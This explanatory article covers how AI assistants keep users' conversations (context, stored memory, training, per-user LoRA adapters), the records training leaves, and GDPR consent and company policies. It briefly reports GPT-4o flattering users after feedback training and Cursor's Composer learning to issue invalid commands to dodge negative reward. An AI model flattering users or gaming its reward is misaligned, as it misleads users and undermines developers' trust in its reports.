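# Privacy when a language model keeps users' conversations in its weights

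## Where an AI assistant can keep a conversation

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, and builds an answer by choosing one word at a time. Companies build AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, around these models. People use these assistants to draft letters, ask about symptoms and talk through family trouble, so the conversations contain a lot of private information, some of it about people who have never used the assistant.

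Information from a conversation can remain after it ends, either as text in a company's database or, if the company uses the conversation for training, as small changes to the numbers inside the model. The difference matters for privacy because a person can find and erase a sentence in a database, but nobody can reliably identify which numbers in a model hold it. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes three layers of memory in an assistant: the text that currently forms the model's input; the logs, profiles and documents that the product stores outside the model; and whatever training has encoded in the model.

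### Weights and how training changes them

The numbers inside a model are its weights, or parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion of them, most of them in large tables called matrices. The model turns the input text into numbers, multiplies them by one matrix after another with some other operations in between, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark).

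Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training sets them, by repeating one small step a very large number of times. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates it with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Suppose the training text continues with "right", and the model so far gives that word a probability of 0.10. The training program first computes the loss, a measure of how bad the prediction was. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, here −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. Next comes the gradient: for every weight, the program works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. Last comes the update, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

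new weight = old weight − η × (gradient for that weight)

The learning rate, η, is a small number that the developers choose. After the update, the model might give "right" a probability of 0.12, for a loss of about 2.12. In practice, the program averages the gradient over a batch of many passages before each update, so each change to a weight usually combines the influence of many texts.

OpenAI says that its models keep no copies of the sentences they train on, only adjusted parameters. That fairly describes the model file, which contains numbers, not documents. But a model with those parameters may still be able to reproduce a particular sentence. Lin notes that language models do reproduce snippets of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous passages.

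Companies usually fine-tune a model after its first long training run, before releasing it. Fine-tuning runs more of the same steps on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers, and usually changes the same weights that hold the model's general knowledge. Once the model is in service, its weights stop changing, because an assistant answering a question runs only the prediction part of the step and computes no loss or gradient.

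Fine-tuning every weight yields a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the adapted model can use the sum of the two:

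W′ = W + BA

B starts as all zeros, so W′ initially equals W, and training changes only A and B. (Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a fixed constant, which is included in B here.) If W is a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, the width of GPT-3's layers, it holds about 151 million numbers, while A and B together hold 98,304 when r = 4. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 this way, the file they had to save for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

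An adapter is a small file that stores a change, BA, to a model's weights. Subtracting BA from the changed weights W′ restores the original weights W, so an operator can keep one copy of the large model and swap adapters. Hu and colleagues intended adapters for different tasks, such as summarizing or writing database queries, but an operator could also make one for each person.

### A conversation kept as text

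Suppose Mara is going abroad and asks an assistant to help her write to a friend who will look in on her brother Tom. She types that Tom takes lithium and adds his phone number. Lithium is a common treatment for bipolar disorder, so Mara has disclosed something about Tom's health as well as a way to reach him. Tom has no account with the company and does not know about the chat.

At first, Mara's message is part of the model's current input. Each time she writes again, the product assembles the conversation so far, adds the company's instructions and any material it has looked up, and passes it all to the model. If she asks two messages later for Tom's number, the model can give it because the digits are still in the input. The input has a maximum length, called the context window. Once the product drops the early messages to make room, or Mara opens a new chat, the model no longer has the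 digits unless the product fetches them from somewhere. Mara can see what she has typed by scrolling up. Nobody needs to delete the input itself, because the product builds a new one for every reply.

The product also saves a transcript so that Mara can reopen the chat tomorrow, and more people can read this copy. OpenAI allows a limited number of its staff and contractors to open users' content to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. If Mara deletes the chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days unless it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from her account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats. Google disconnects those chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity (*Gemini Apps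 Privacy Notice*, 2026). Disconnecting the chat protects Mara more than Tom, because his name and number are in the message.

The feature that companies call memory is external memory. The product stores notes, summaries or old chats outside the model and places them in the input when they seem useful, without changing the model's weights. Suppose the software writes a note saying that Mara has a brother, Tom, who takes lithium. Weeks later she asks for ideas for a family holiday, the software finds the note and puts it in the input, and the reply mentions Tom's medication.

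How much of this Mara can list depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, everything Claude remembers about a user appears under a list of topics that the user can open, edit or delete. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar list for the facts a user has asked Gemini to save. ChatGPT shows a summary, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* calls a high-level view that may leave out details.

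Claude might never write the note about lithium, because Anthropic keeps sensitive subjects out of memory by default. However, Anthropic gives "your health" as an example, which may not cover Tom's health. Anthropic also names things that are always off limits, such as government ID and financial account numbers, but it doesn't list phone numbers among them.

Mara can easily delete the note, but she has to know that it is separate from the chat. At OpenAI and Anthropic, deleting a conversation can leave behind a memory that the software made from it, so she would have to delete each separately. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

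### The same conversation in the weights

Now suppose that Mara's settings allow training, and that the company pools her chat with those of many other users. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the data it may use includes the entire conversation. Companies do some cleaning first. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that Anthropic detaches chats from the user's ID and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Detaching the ID removes Mara's email address, but Tom's phone number is removed or obscured only if the automated tools catch it.

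If the phone number gets through, the training step treats it like any other text. (This is the simplest case, in which the company trains on the words of the chat themselves; there are several other methods.) After the words "my brother Tom takes", the model may give "lithium" a probability of one in ten thousand, for a loss of about 9.2, and the update raises that probability slightly. Grammar and general knowledge help little in guessing the later digits of the phone number, so the model starts at roughly one in ten for each. Training can lower the loss on those digits mainly by making this particular number more likely. One pass over one message may do that only slightly, and later updates may undo it.

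These shared weights serve every user, and many people's data have shaped them. The company's engineers can open the file, but they will see billions of numerical values and no sentence about Tom. Neither Mara nor the company can get a list of what the weights hold about her brother. Yet more people could come across the information here than in any of the text copies, because anyone who uses the model can send it prompts. If training left a strong enough trace, a stranger's prompt could in principle make the model output the number.

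Deletion is also harder. Mara can erase the chat and the note, and Anthropic promises to leave a deleted conversation out of future training, but erasing the text doesn't change a model that the company has already trained on it. To remove Tom from that model, the company would have to retrain it without Mara's chat or find a way to alter the trained weights. Anthropic warns users that their rights over its training data are limited and that acting on such requests is complex. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, rates memory inside a model as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion, and memory outside it as the strongest. However, its "inside" category includes temporary caches and adapters along with the main weights, and the deletion rating is too low for adapters.

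A per-user adapter shows why. The company leaves the shared matrix W alone and trains a small pair of matrices, A and B, on Mara's conversations only. It loads them only when she is signed in. Tom's number may now have left a trace in BA, and Mara still can't read or list it, just as she couldn't in the shared weights. But a stranger's prompts run through W without her adapter, so a stranger can't use them to extract the number. Only Mara and anyone who holds a copy of the adapter file, normally including the company, could do that.

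That last exposure might be avoidable. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an overnight training run for such an adapter took 8.2 hours on a consumer graphics card, so Mara could keep the adapter on her own computer. In those tests, however, an outside company's model turned the conversations into training examples, so with the same setup her chats would still leave her computer.

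The company can delete everything the adapter holds by erasing one small file and any copies. This doesn't affect anyone else's assistant, because W never changed. To remove the information about Tom but keep the rest of what the adapter holds about Mara, the company has to train a new adapter without that chat. Someone also has to delete the transcript, which is stored separately.

A LoRA adapter is personal only if it is trained on one person's data. A company can also train a single adapter on a million users' chats and load it for everyone. For privacy purposes, that adapter belongs with the shared weights, because the company cannot simply remove one person's part, and erasing the adapter would undo the training on all million users' chats.

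### What assistants do in late 2026

The memory features of the mainstream assistants mostly work with text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe theirs as saved facts, summaries and searches through old chats. Dennis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the major platforms never update weights for individual users. Per-user adapters remain mainly a research proposal.

AI companies commonly train models on pooled chats, separately from any memory feature. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic trains Claude on the chats of consumers who allow it. Google trains its models on saved Gemini activity while the Keep Activity setting is on. Business customers usually have different terms, and OpenAI does not train on their content by default.

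Two common beliefs about chatbots are therefore wrong, as Lin points out. An assistant doesn't learn from each chat as it happens. When Mara's assistant brings up Tom's lithium in a new conversation, it looks like learning, but the software has only put an old note back into the input. Other people believe that a chatbot never learns from chats, usually because they know, correctly, that the weights stay fixed while people use the model. But the company trains new weights for the next version, and Mara's chat may be in the training data.

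ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and training. Turning off memory stops ChatGPT from personalizing its replies but doesn't change the training setting. Opting out of training applies only to new conversations and leaves the memory notes in place. When the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as on chats, so a note about Tom saved as text in Mara's account could end up in the model weights used for everyone.

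## How conversations are written into the weights

Developers must turn a user's conversation into training examples before it can change a model's weights, and their method determines which of the user's words the model learns to produce. Companies that train a shared model on pooled chats can choose among several methods, some of which never train the model to reproduce what the user typed. Researchers who train an adapter for one person usually want it to retain what that person said, so they may rewrite each fact dozens of times and train on all the versions.

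### From pooled chats to a shared model

The company first collects the chats it may use, mostly according to users' settings. But if a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. If Mara gave the assistant's draft of her letter a thumbs up, Tom's phone number could be included in the training data.

Next the company cleans the text. OpenAI tries to remove personal identifiers from its training sets "wherever possible". It also removes duplicate content to lower the risk that a model repeats its training data. At Anthropic, only a few people who work on training can open the chats, which no longer carry a user ID. Anthropic may keep these copies for up to five years, according to the privacy company DeleteMe.

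In 2025, OpenAI said it updates the models in ChatGPT by fine-tuning them on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies. Users' chats can supply material for either stage.

The fine-tuning stage is called supervised because each example pairs a request with a good answer. Mara's request could become such an example. The answer might be the assistant's own draft, or a better letter that a contractor or another model wrote later. The developers choose which tokens count toward the loss. If they count all of them, training makes the model more likely to produce Mara's own words, including "my brother Tom takes lithium". Developers often count only the answer, so training makes the model more likely to produce the letter and uses Mara's words only as input.

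The letter may well repeat Tom's number, since the friend needs it. But the number is already in the input, so the model can copy it. If the model gives each digit a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 per digit, compared with 2.3 when it guesses among ten digits. A small loss normally means a small gradient, so training on the answer alone should do little to store the number in the weights. It mostly strengthens the model's general tendency to copy phone numbers into letters. However, if the developers cut a long chat into pieces and the letter ends up in an example without Mara's first message, the model can't copy the number from the input, and this protection is lost.

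For Tom, a lot depends on whether Mara's messages count toward the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain this on their pages about training on users' data.

Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights at the time, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, but the company can use the rating later. It can train a separate reward model, which takes in a conversation and outputs only a score. Nobody can get a phone number out of that model just by asking, but Mara's chat has still helped shape its weights. The company can also use direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on pairs of replies without a reward model. If Mara rejected the first draft and liked the second, training makes the second more likely relative to the first.

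Reinforcement learning needs only the request from the chat. The model writes several new replies to it, and a reward model or some other scoring program gives each reply a reward, R. In the simplest version, each reply then changes the weights by this amount:

change in weights = η × (R − b) × (gradient of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the whole reply, and b is the average reward for replies to that request. The update makes a reply more likely if it scores above average and less likely if it scores below. It may train the model to write a letter about Tom's lithium, but mainly in answer to a request that already mentions it. It never directly trains the model to produce Mara's message.

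Ratings can still change a shared model a great deal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that they complained. The company blamed overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Those ratings trained the model to adopt a manner that many users had rewarded, which is very different from storing one user's secrets in the weights.

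### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, can release several updates to its coding model, Composer, in a day. By comparison, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes Cursor's process. The company's software records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals, computes a change to all of the model's weights, tests the updated model and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a test on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

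Composer is a product whose customers share the same weights. Each version stays fixed while it is in service, but what a customer does in the morning can help shape the version that other customers use that evening. Composer's replies are edits to customers' code, so training could make it more or less likely to produce a customer's file names, or a password someone left in a file. But Jackson and colleagues say that the reward signal is noisy and that they need large batches, which dilutes the effect of any one customer.

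Frequent retraining can also write unintended habits into the weights. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer therefore never received a negative reward for an invalid command, and it learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

Elsewhere, similar loops are still at the research stage. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on the feedback implicit in real conversations, so users don't have to rate anything. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes collecting experience wherever people use a model and sending it to the developer's server to update the model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) updated a small model, Qwen3-8B, in two rounds, first with feedback collected in advance and then with feedback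 on the updated model's own answers. Scores rose after both rounds, but a program simulated the users. Real conversations are hard for outside researchers to get, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* notes that few open collections exist.

### Training an adapter on one person's conversations

A per-user adapter can be trained with the same training step on one person's history. The simplest version is One PEFT Per User, which Tan and colleagues proposed in 2024. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.) Dennis and colleagues describe the method as training each user's adapter directly on that user's raw history. One of its tests is predicting what title a particular researcher would give a paper.

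Training on raw conversation history may be enough for a model to pick up someone's style, but it teaches facts poorly. Dennis and colleagues cite an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented facts. Models that saw a fact in only one wording memorized it but failed to answer simple questions phrased differently. Models trained on many paraphrases answered reliably. The experiment concerned a model's first long training run, and Dennis and colleagues assume that fine-tuning works the same way. If it does, then to remember Tom's medication, an adapter needs many more sentences about it than the one Mara wrote.

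#### PLUM

*On the Way to LLM Personalization* (Magister, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) gets the extra sentences by turning each conversation into questions and answers. Its pipeline, PLUM, prompts the model to write as many reasonable questions about a conversation as it can, and then to answer them. Some questions are open ("What did we discuss about …?") and others are yes-or-no. PLUM also adds questions about related subjects that never came up, with the answer "no", because a model trained without them answers yes to everything. For Mara's chat, the training set might contain a question about whether she had discussed Tom's lithium, and another about whether she had discussed an illness Tom has never had.

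The training program then runs through one conversation's pairs ten times before it moves on to the next conversation. Every example opens with the same fixed instructions. With the ordinary loss, the model quickly learned those and little else, so Magister and colleagues gave more weight to the part that matters:

L = H(instructions) + 10 × H(question and answer)

H is the ordinary loss. It is computed on the question as well as the answer, so training also makes the model more likely to produce the questions, including any personal details they contain.

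The test used 100 short conversations, each made up of a prompt written by a person and a reply from Llama 3 8B, the small open model that PLUM also trained. The conversations yielded 3,726 question-answer pairs, and the team held back two yes-or-no questions per conversation for testing. After training, the model answered 81.5% of these correctly. Retrieval, a form of external memory that searches stored text for the best matches, scored 83.5% when it searched the same question-answer pairs and 86.5% when it searched the original conversations.

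PLUM's score is less impressive than it looks. The untrained model answered "no" every time, which scored 50%. Leaving out the system prompt, a fixed part of the instructions, cut PLUM's score to 75.0%. The score also depended heavily on how the model was trained. With the ordinary loss and the same instructions, accuracy was 41.0%, and after twenty training passes instead of ten, the model produced only incoherent sentences. The model never learned some of the conversations.

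The more important limit for Mara is that the questions test whether the model can tell that a subject came up, not whether it can repeat what she said. The team also chose prompts that ask for general knowledge, so the conversations probably contained few personal details. An adapter could pass this test without being able to produce Tom's phone number. Even so, Magister and colleagues warn that personal information may end up in the weights and that an attacker may extract it.

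#### Reflection, synthesis and training

Dennis and colleagues test for the details themselves. Their pipeline has three stages. In the first, reflection, a large model reads the transcript three times, each time listing short statements of fact. The software merges the lists and drops duplicates that share a name, so the same information often remains in several wordings. In the second stage, synthesis, the large model writes 20 short dialogues for each statement, like those the user might later have with the assistant. Some ask for the fact directly, while others describe a situation in which it matters. In the third stage, they train a LoRA adapter on the dialogues, computing the loss on the user's turns as well as the assistant's.

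Each underlying piece of information appears in 40 to 60 of the dialogues on average, and the adapter is trained on the full set eight times. It is therefore trained on each piece an average of 320 to 480 times, though the user may have said it only once.

To test the pipeline, the team had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten long conversations between a programmer and an assistant, and three continuations of each. They drew 1,146 questions from the original ten. Of these, 808 were about project details, such as the name of a tool or the address of a server, and others were about the user's preferences or lessons from past mistakes. The trained model had to answer from its weights, with no conversation in its input.

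The comparison method was repeated summarizing, which coding assistants use when a conversation outgrows the context window. In each of three rounds, a model cut the text to about a sixth of its length, and a new continuation followed. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly with each method.

| What the model had to work with | All questions | Project particulars |
|---|---|---|
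| Nothing | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| Summary after three rounds | 36.8% | 31.5% |
| Adapter only | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| Full original conversation | 90.1% | 89.3% |

The result on project details matters most for privacy because a detail such as a server address, like a phone number, is hard to guess from general knowledge. An adapter that correctly answers 78% of questions about these details has stored a lot of specific information, even though the judging was lenient about exact wording.

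For several reasons, the comparison may overstate how well storing conversations in weights would work in practice. The same model wrote the conversations, extracted the facts, wrote the training dialogues and test questions, and judged the answers. The training dialogues also had the same format as the test. Repeated summarizing is a weak baseline because it discards most of the text, and Dennis and colleagues didn't compare their adapter with a search through the saved conversations, the method that beat PLUM. The experiment shows that an adapter can hold many details of a conversation, but not that an assistant needs an adapter to remember them.

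The cost may keep such adapters out of ordinary products for a while. Dennis and colleagues estimate it at around $5 per user per night on rented hardware, or about $150 a month for someone who uses the assistant every day.

### Adapters for teams, and weights that change during use

The closest thing to a commercial version comes from Engram, a startup that trains models on an organization's own information. It launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding, Quartz (2026) reported. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, cofounder Jessy Lin explains that Engram trains several types of adapters for each team on material including the team's documents, its conversations with AI agents, and the feedback it gives them. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram's first product is a service that lets other software use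 its agents in large shared workspaces. Engram's work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in August 2026.

A team adapter is more private than the shared model but less private than Mara's own adapter, because only her colleagues can query it. If Mara asked an agent at work to help her arrange leave because Tom was ill, and the company trained the team's adapter on that conversation, the answer to a coworker's question about her schedule might reveal Tom's illness. Dan Biderman, Engram's other founder in the interview, says the method would work equally well for individuals. The company began with teams because they have built up more material, and Biderman expects people's own computers and phones to be useful targets one day.

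Test-time training changes the weights while the model is in use. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the technology, says it stores a conversation's history in a fixed-size set of weights. Memory use then stays flat however long the conversation runs, but the provider has to serve a separate model to each person. No mainstream assistant works this way. The privacy effect would depend on whether the provider keeps the changed weights after the chat ends. If it discards them, they last no longer than the text in the context window. If it saves them, Mara has something much like a per-user adapter, except that it was trained while she typed.

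### The copies that training leaves behind

Each stage of training produces something the operator can keep, so training adds to the records of a conversation. Mara's message contains at least two facts about Tom: his medication and his phone number. The table lists what could exist after training if the adapter is trained with the pipeline of Dennis and colleagues and the shared model with the methods described above.

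| Record | Adapter for Mara | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The chat in her history | The chat in her history |
| Prepared text | A list of facts, with Tom's medication and number each in two or three wordings | A copy without her user ID, and without Tom's number if the filter caught it |
| New text | 40 to 60 dialogues about each fact | A better letter by a contractor or another model; new replies from reinforcement learning |
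| Ratings | None | Her thumbs up, with the whole chat attached |
| Intermediate weights | Eight saved versions of the adapter, one for each pass | Saved versions of the model; possibly a reward model |
| Final weights | One adapter | The released model, and later models built from it |

No operator has to keep all of these, and some may delete most of them quickly. There can also be others, such as logs of the transcript and dialogues kept by the outside company whose model did the reflection and synthesis.

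The list of facts may be the most sensitive record. To learn about Tom from the transcript, someone would have to read a conversation about a trip, whereas the list includes, in one line, a medication that reveals his diagnosis. The list can also be wrong. If the large model misread the message and wrote that Mara takes lithium, synthesis would repeat the mistake in dozens of dialogues, and the adapter would learn it.

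The dialogues are harder to find and erase than the original message. Searching for Tom's phone number should find most of the dialogues that contain it. But a dialogue about "my brother's prescription" may not name Tom, so a search for his name would miss it.

Rewriting also undoes a common protection, the removal of duplicates. OpenAI removes them because repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce its training data. The adapter pipeline deliberately repeats facts in varied wording, which a filter for exact duplicates would not catch. This is much less dangerous in an adapter that only Mara can load than in a shared model. But a company could use the same technique to train a shared model on pooled chats, and strangers could then query that model. OpenAI says that it increasingly uses synthetic data in some of its training, and that such data may support privacy. Whether it does depends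 on the source material, since dialogues written from Mara's facts still contain those facts.

Operators have practical reasons to keep the intermediate records too. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) updated adapters repeatedly and examined each saved version. Some updates did harm that didn't show up in the models' task scores, so an operator might want to keep old versions to check or restore.

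Whether an operator has to keep old data depends on how it trains the model. PLUM can discard a conversation after training on it, because each round of training continues from the last. Dennis and colleagues instead trained a new adapter on the facts from every conversation so far. An operator who does this every night has to keep either the transcripts or the lists of facts. If Mara deletes the chat but the operator keeps the list of facts, the next night's training will write Tom's medication into her new adapter.

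## Consent to training on conversations

Whether a company should hold any of these records depends first on whether Mara agreed to the training. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbot companies use consumer conversations for training by default, so she never has to say yes. European privacy law doesn't treat a user's silence as consent, so companies there generally rely on a legal ground that doesn't require consent.

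### What valid consent would require

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear action. Its preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes.

To give informed consent, Mara would need to know that training changes a model everyone uses, that staff may read her chat, how long the company keeps it, and that she can't fully take it back. Being told that the company uses her chats to "improve" its services isn't enough. She would also need to know what each switch covers. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists separate controls for chats, for voice recordings and for the working environments of Codex, its programming agent. The main switch also has exceptions. OpenAI may train on what users type in sessions under Daybreak, a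 program that gives approved users access for more sensitive security work, even when they have turned training off.

A free choice means users can refuse training without losing something unrelated. ChatGPT does this well by letting them turn off training and keep their chat history. Google uses the same setting to save Gemini chats and to allow training on them, so users can't refuse training and still save their chats.

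The GDPR also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A switch in the settings menu meets that standard, but its effect depends on when Mara uses it. Suppose she writes about Tom in March. The company copies her chat into a training set in May, trains on it in June and releases the new model in September.

Suppose a user had a chat with ChatGPT in March. If she opts out of training in April, OpenAI could still leave that chat out, but it promises only to exclude new conversations, so to be safe she should delete the chat too. If she waits until late May to delete it, OpenAI may still keep the training copy, because its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes an exception for de-identified chats. By October the model is finished, and OpenAI can't separate her chat's effect on the weights from the effects of other users' chats.

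When a user withdraws consent to training on their conversations, the withdrawal applies to training that hasn't happened yet. This limit is partly reflected in the GDPR, under which withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. Whether a regulator could still order changes to the finished model depends in part on whether the law treats weights as personal data. If the company keeps the weights trained on each user's conversations in a separate file, called an adapter, it could honor even a late withdrawal by deleting that file.

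### Legitimate interests and the right to object

Consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing personal data. The big AI companies have generally claimed another, "legitimate interest", for training on such data. Fortune (2024) called this the vaguest ground available. Chiara (2025), in a law journal report from Italy, describes OpenAI as relying on it.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) says that a company using this ground must identify an interest of its own or of someone else, show that using the data is necessary for that interest, and weigh it against the interests and rights of the people concerned, with particular care for children. The Irish regulator's view matters because it is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters in Ireland.

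The first part is easy for an AI company to show, since it has an interest in a better model. Necessity is harder to show, because the company might get most of the benefit from volunteers' chats, or from chats with the personal details removed. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had explicitly opted in, and it still produced a leading assistant. This suggests that a company can build a good model without taking everyone's chats by default, though more chats might still help.

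The balance depends on how sensitive the data is, what safeguards the company has, and what people could reasonably expect when they shared it. Mara may have seen a notice about training, but Tom has never seen one.

People also have a right to object to the use of their data. Under the GDPR's general rule, the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests. Companies usually offer an opt-out switch that requires no explanation. Chiara reports that OpenAI also set up a way to object through its website, linked from its privacy policy.

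Consent and legitimate interest differ mainly in what happens when a user does nothing. A company that needs consent has to leave that user's chats out of training, while one that relies on legitimate interest can include them. Once a model has been trained, neither withdrawing consent nor objecting changes it.

#### Health and other sensitive data

The GDPR sets a stricter rule for "special categories" of data, which include information about a person's health, sex life, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and union membership. A company may use such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and information that the person has clearly made public, but not a company's legitimate interest.

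The fact that Tom takes lithium is health data. Mara can't consent for him because he is an adult, and he hasn't made the information public. A company that trains on her message in Europe would therefore need another exception, or a filter that removes the sentence first. This problem would come up constantly, because people often ask assistants about their own and other people's symptoms and medicines.

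On December 4, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* that several companies had intended to train on data from private messaging services. Their AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, would have gained access to the messages when a user connected an email or messaging account. The regulator told the companies that training on private communications is a serious intrusion and doesn't comply with the GDPR. The companies, which it didn't name, committed not to do it.

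Several companies also promised not to train on special category data, but the regulator said its talks on this and other issues were continuing. The statement doesn't settle Mara's case, because it describes private communications as services such as email and direct messaging, and she typed Tom's details into the assistant herself. If the companies' promises on health data cover ordinary chats, they would protect the sentence about lithium but not Tom's phone number.

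### What six companies' policies disclosed

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so most of what is known about American practice comes from the companies' own policies. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights to see, correct and delete their data and to limit the use of sensitive information, but it doesn't prohibit companies from collecting personal data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used that law as the main standard for comparing Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

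The team started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to other policies that covered its chatbot. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the documents they found during sign-up and in the settings, which brought the total to 28. They sorted the contents by hand, using categories drawn from the California law, parts of the GDPR and AI training practices, and a second team member checked each person's work. Because the method relies on what companies disclose, it can't show what they do with the data.

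All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose privacy policies didn't mention AI training. King and colleagues relied on a notice in Amazon's chatbot, Nova, saying that the company may review and retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their comparison table therefore marks Amazon's default as "not specified". They are also inconsistent about Google, listing a way to opt out in the table but saying in the text that there is no clear one.

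The policies made informed consent difficult. The team had to read six documents for OpenAI alone, and for nearly every company they found practices in secondary pages that the main policy left out. Only Microsoft listed specific details it removes from chats before training, including names, phone numbers and sensitive personal data. If Microsoft's filter works as described, it would remove Tom's number and perhaps his medication, but it might leave "my brother" and enough about the trip for a friend to recognize the family.

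Four of the six also appeared to train on children's chats. Microsoft said it didn't train Copilot on signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, though it didn't check their ages. Google trained on the chats of teenagers between 13 and 18 only if they opted in. King and colleagues inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI likely trained on older children's chats, because those companies accepted users from age 13 and didn't say they treated those users' chats differently. OpenAI now lets a parent or guardian manage the setting for a linked teen account.

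Organizations get better terms than individual users. OpenAI excludes business customers' conversations from training by default, along with those in education and healthcare workspaces, and Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to its commercial customers. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which organizations get privacy automatically and ordinary users have to ask for it. If Mara wrote the same letter in a ChatGPT workspace run by her employer, Tom's details would stay out of training unless the employer had opted in.

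### Defaults and retention in 2026

The table compares the five largest consumer assistants. The entries for Meta and Microsoft and Google's 18-month figure come from the 2025 policies that King and colleagues read. The other entries come from the companies' own pages.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | How long it keeps chats | Rated replies | Chats it already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Opting out covers new conversations only |
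| Anthropic | User makes a choice at sign-up or in a pop-up | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Stores the whole conversation; keeps feedback for five years | Leaves deleted chats out of future training |
| Google | On while Keep Activity is on | 18 months by default; up to three years if a reviewer has read them | Trains on feedback | Keeps reviewed chats after the user deletes her activity |
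| Meta | On, with no clear way to opt out | As long as it says it needs them | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | On, with an opt-out; signed-in minors excluded | For a limited time | Not specified | Not specified |

None of the commitments in the last column offers to take a chat out of a model that the company has already trained.

OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, and Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, whatever the user's main training setting. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If Mara saves one, it becomes a regular chat and follows her usual training setting. She could have written her letter in a temporary or incognito chat if she had thought about training before typing Tom's name.

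#### Anthropic's change in 2025

Anthropic's policy change shows how much the design of a choice matters. In August 2025, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* announced that Anthropic would begin asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats. New users would choose while signing up. Existing users would see a pop-up and had until October 8 to decide. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

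The pop-up is closer to consent than a setting users never see, because everyone had to respond to it and could keep using Claude after saying no. But its training switch was already on, so someone who clicked "Accept" to get back to work agreed to training without touching the switch. King and colleagues count the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Under the GDPR's rule on pre-ticked boxes, that click would be hard to call consent to training.

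The new terms covered only new chats and old chats that the user resumed. If Mara had written about Tom in 2024 and reopened the chat in 2026 to ask for a shorter letter, the whole conversation would have become eligible for training.

Allowing training also extended the time that Anthropic keeps the text from 30 days to five years. A user who consents therefore agrees that her conversation may leave a trace in the weights and that the transcript will be stored for much longer. She can change her mind about training at any time.

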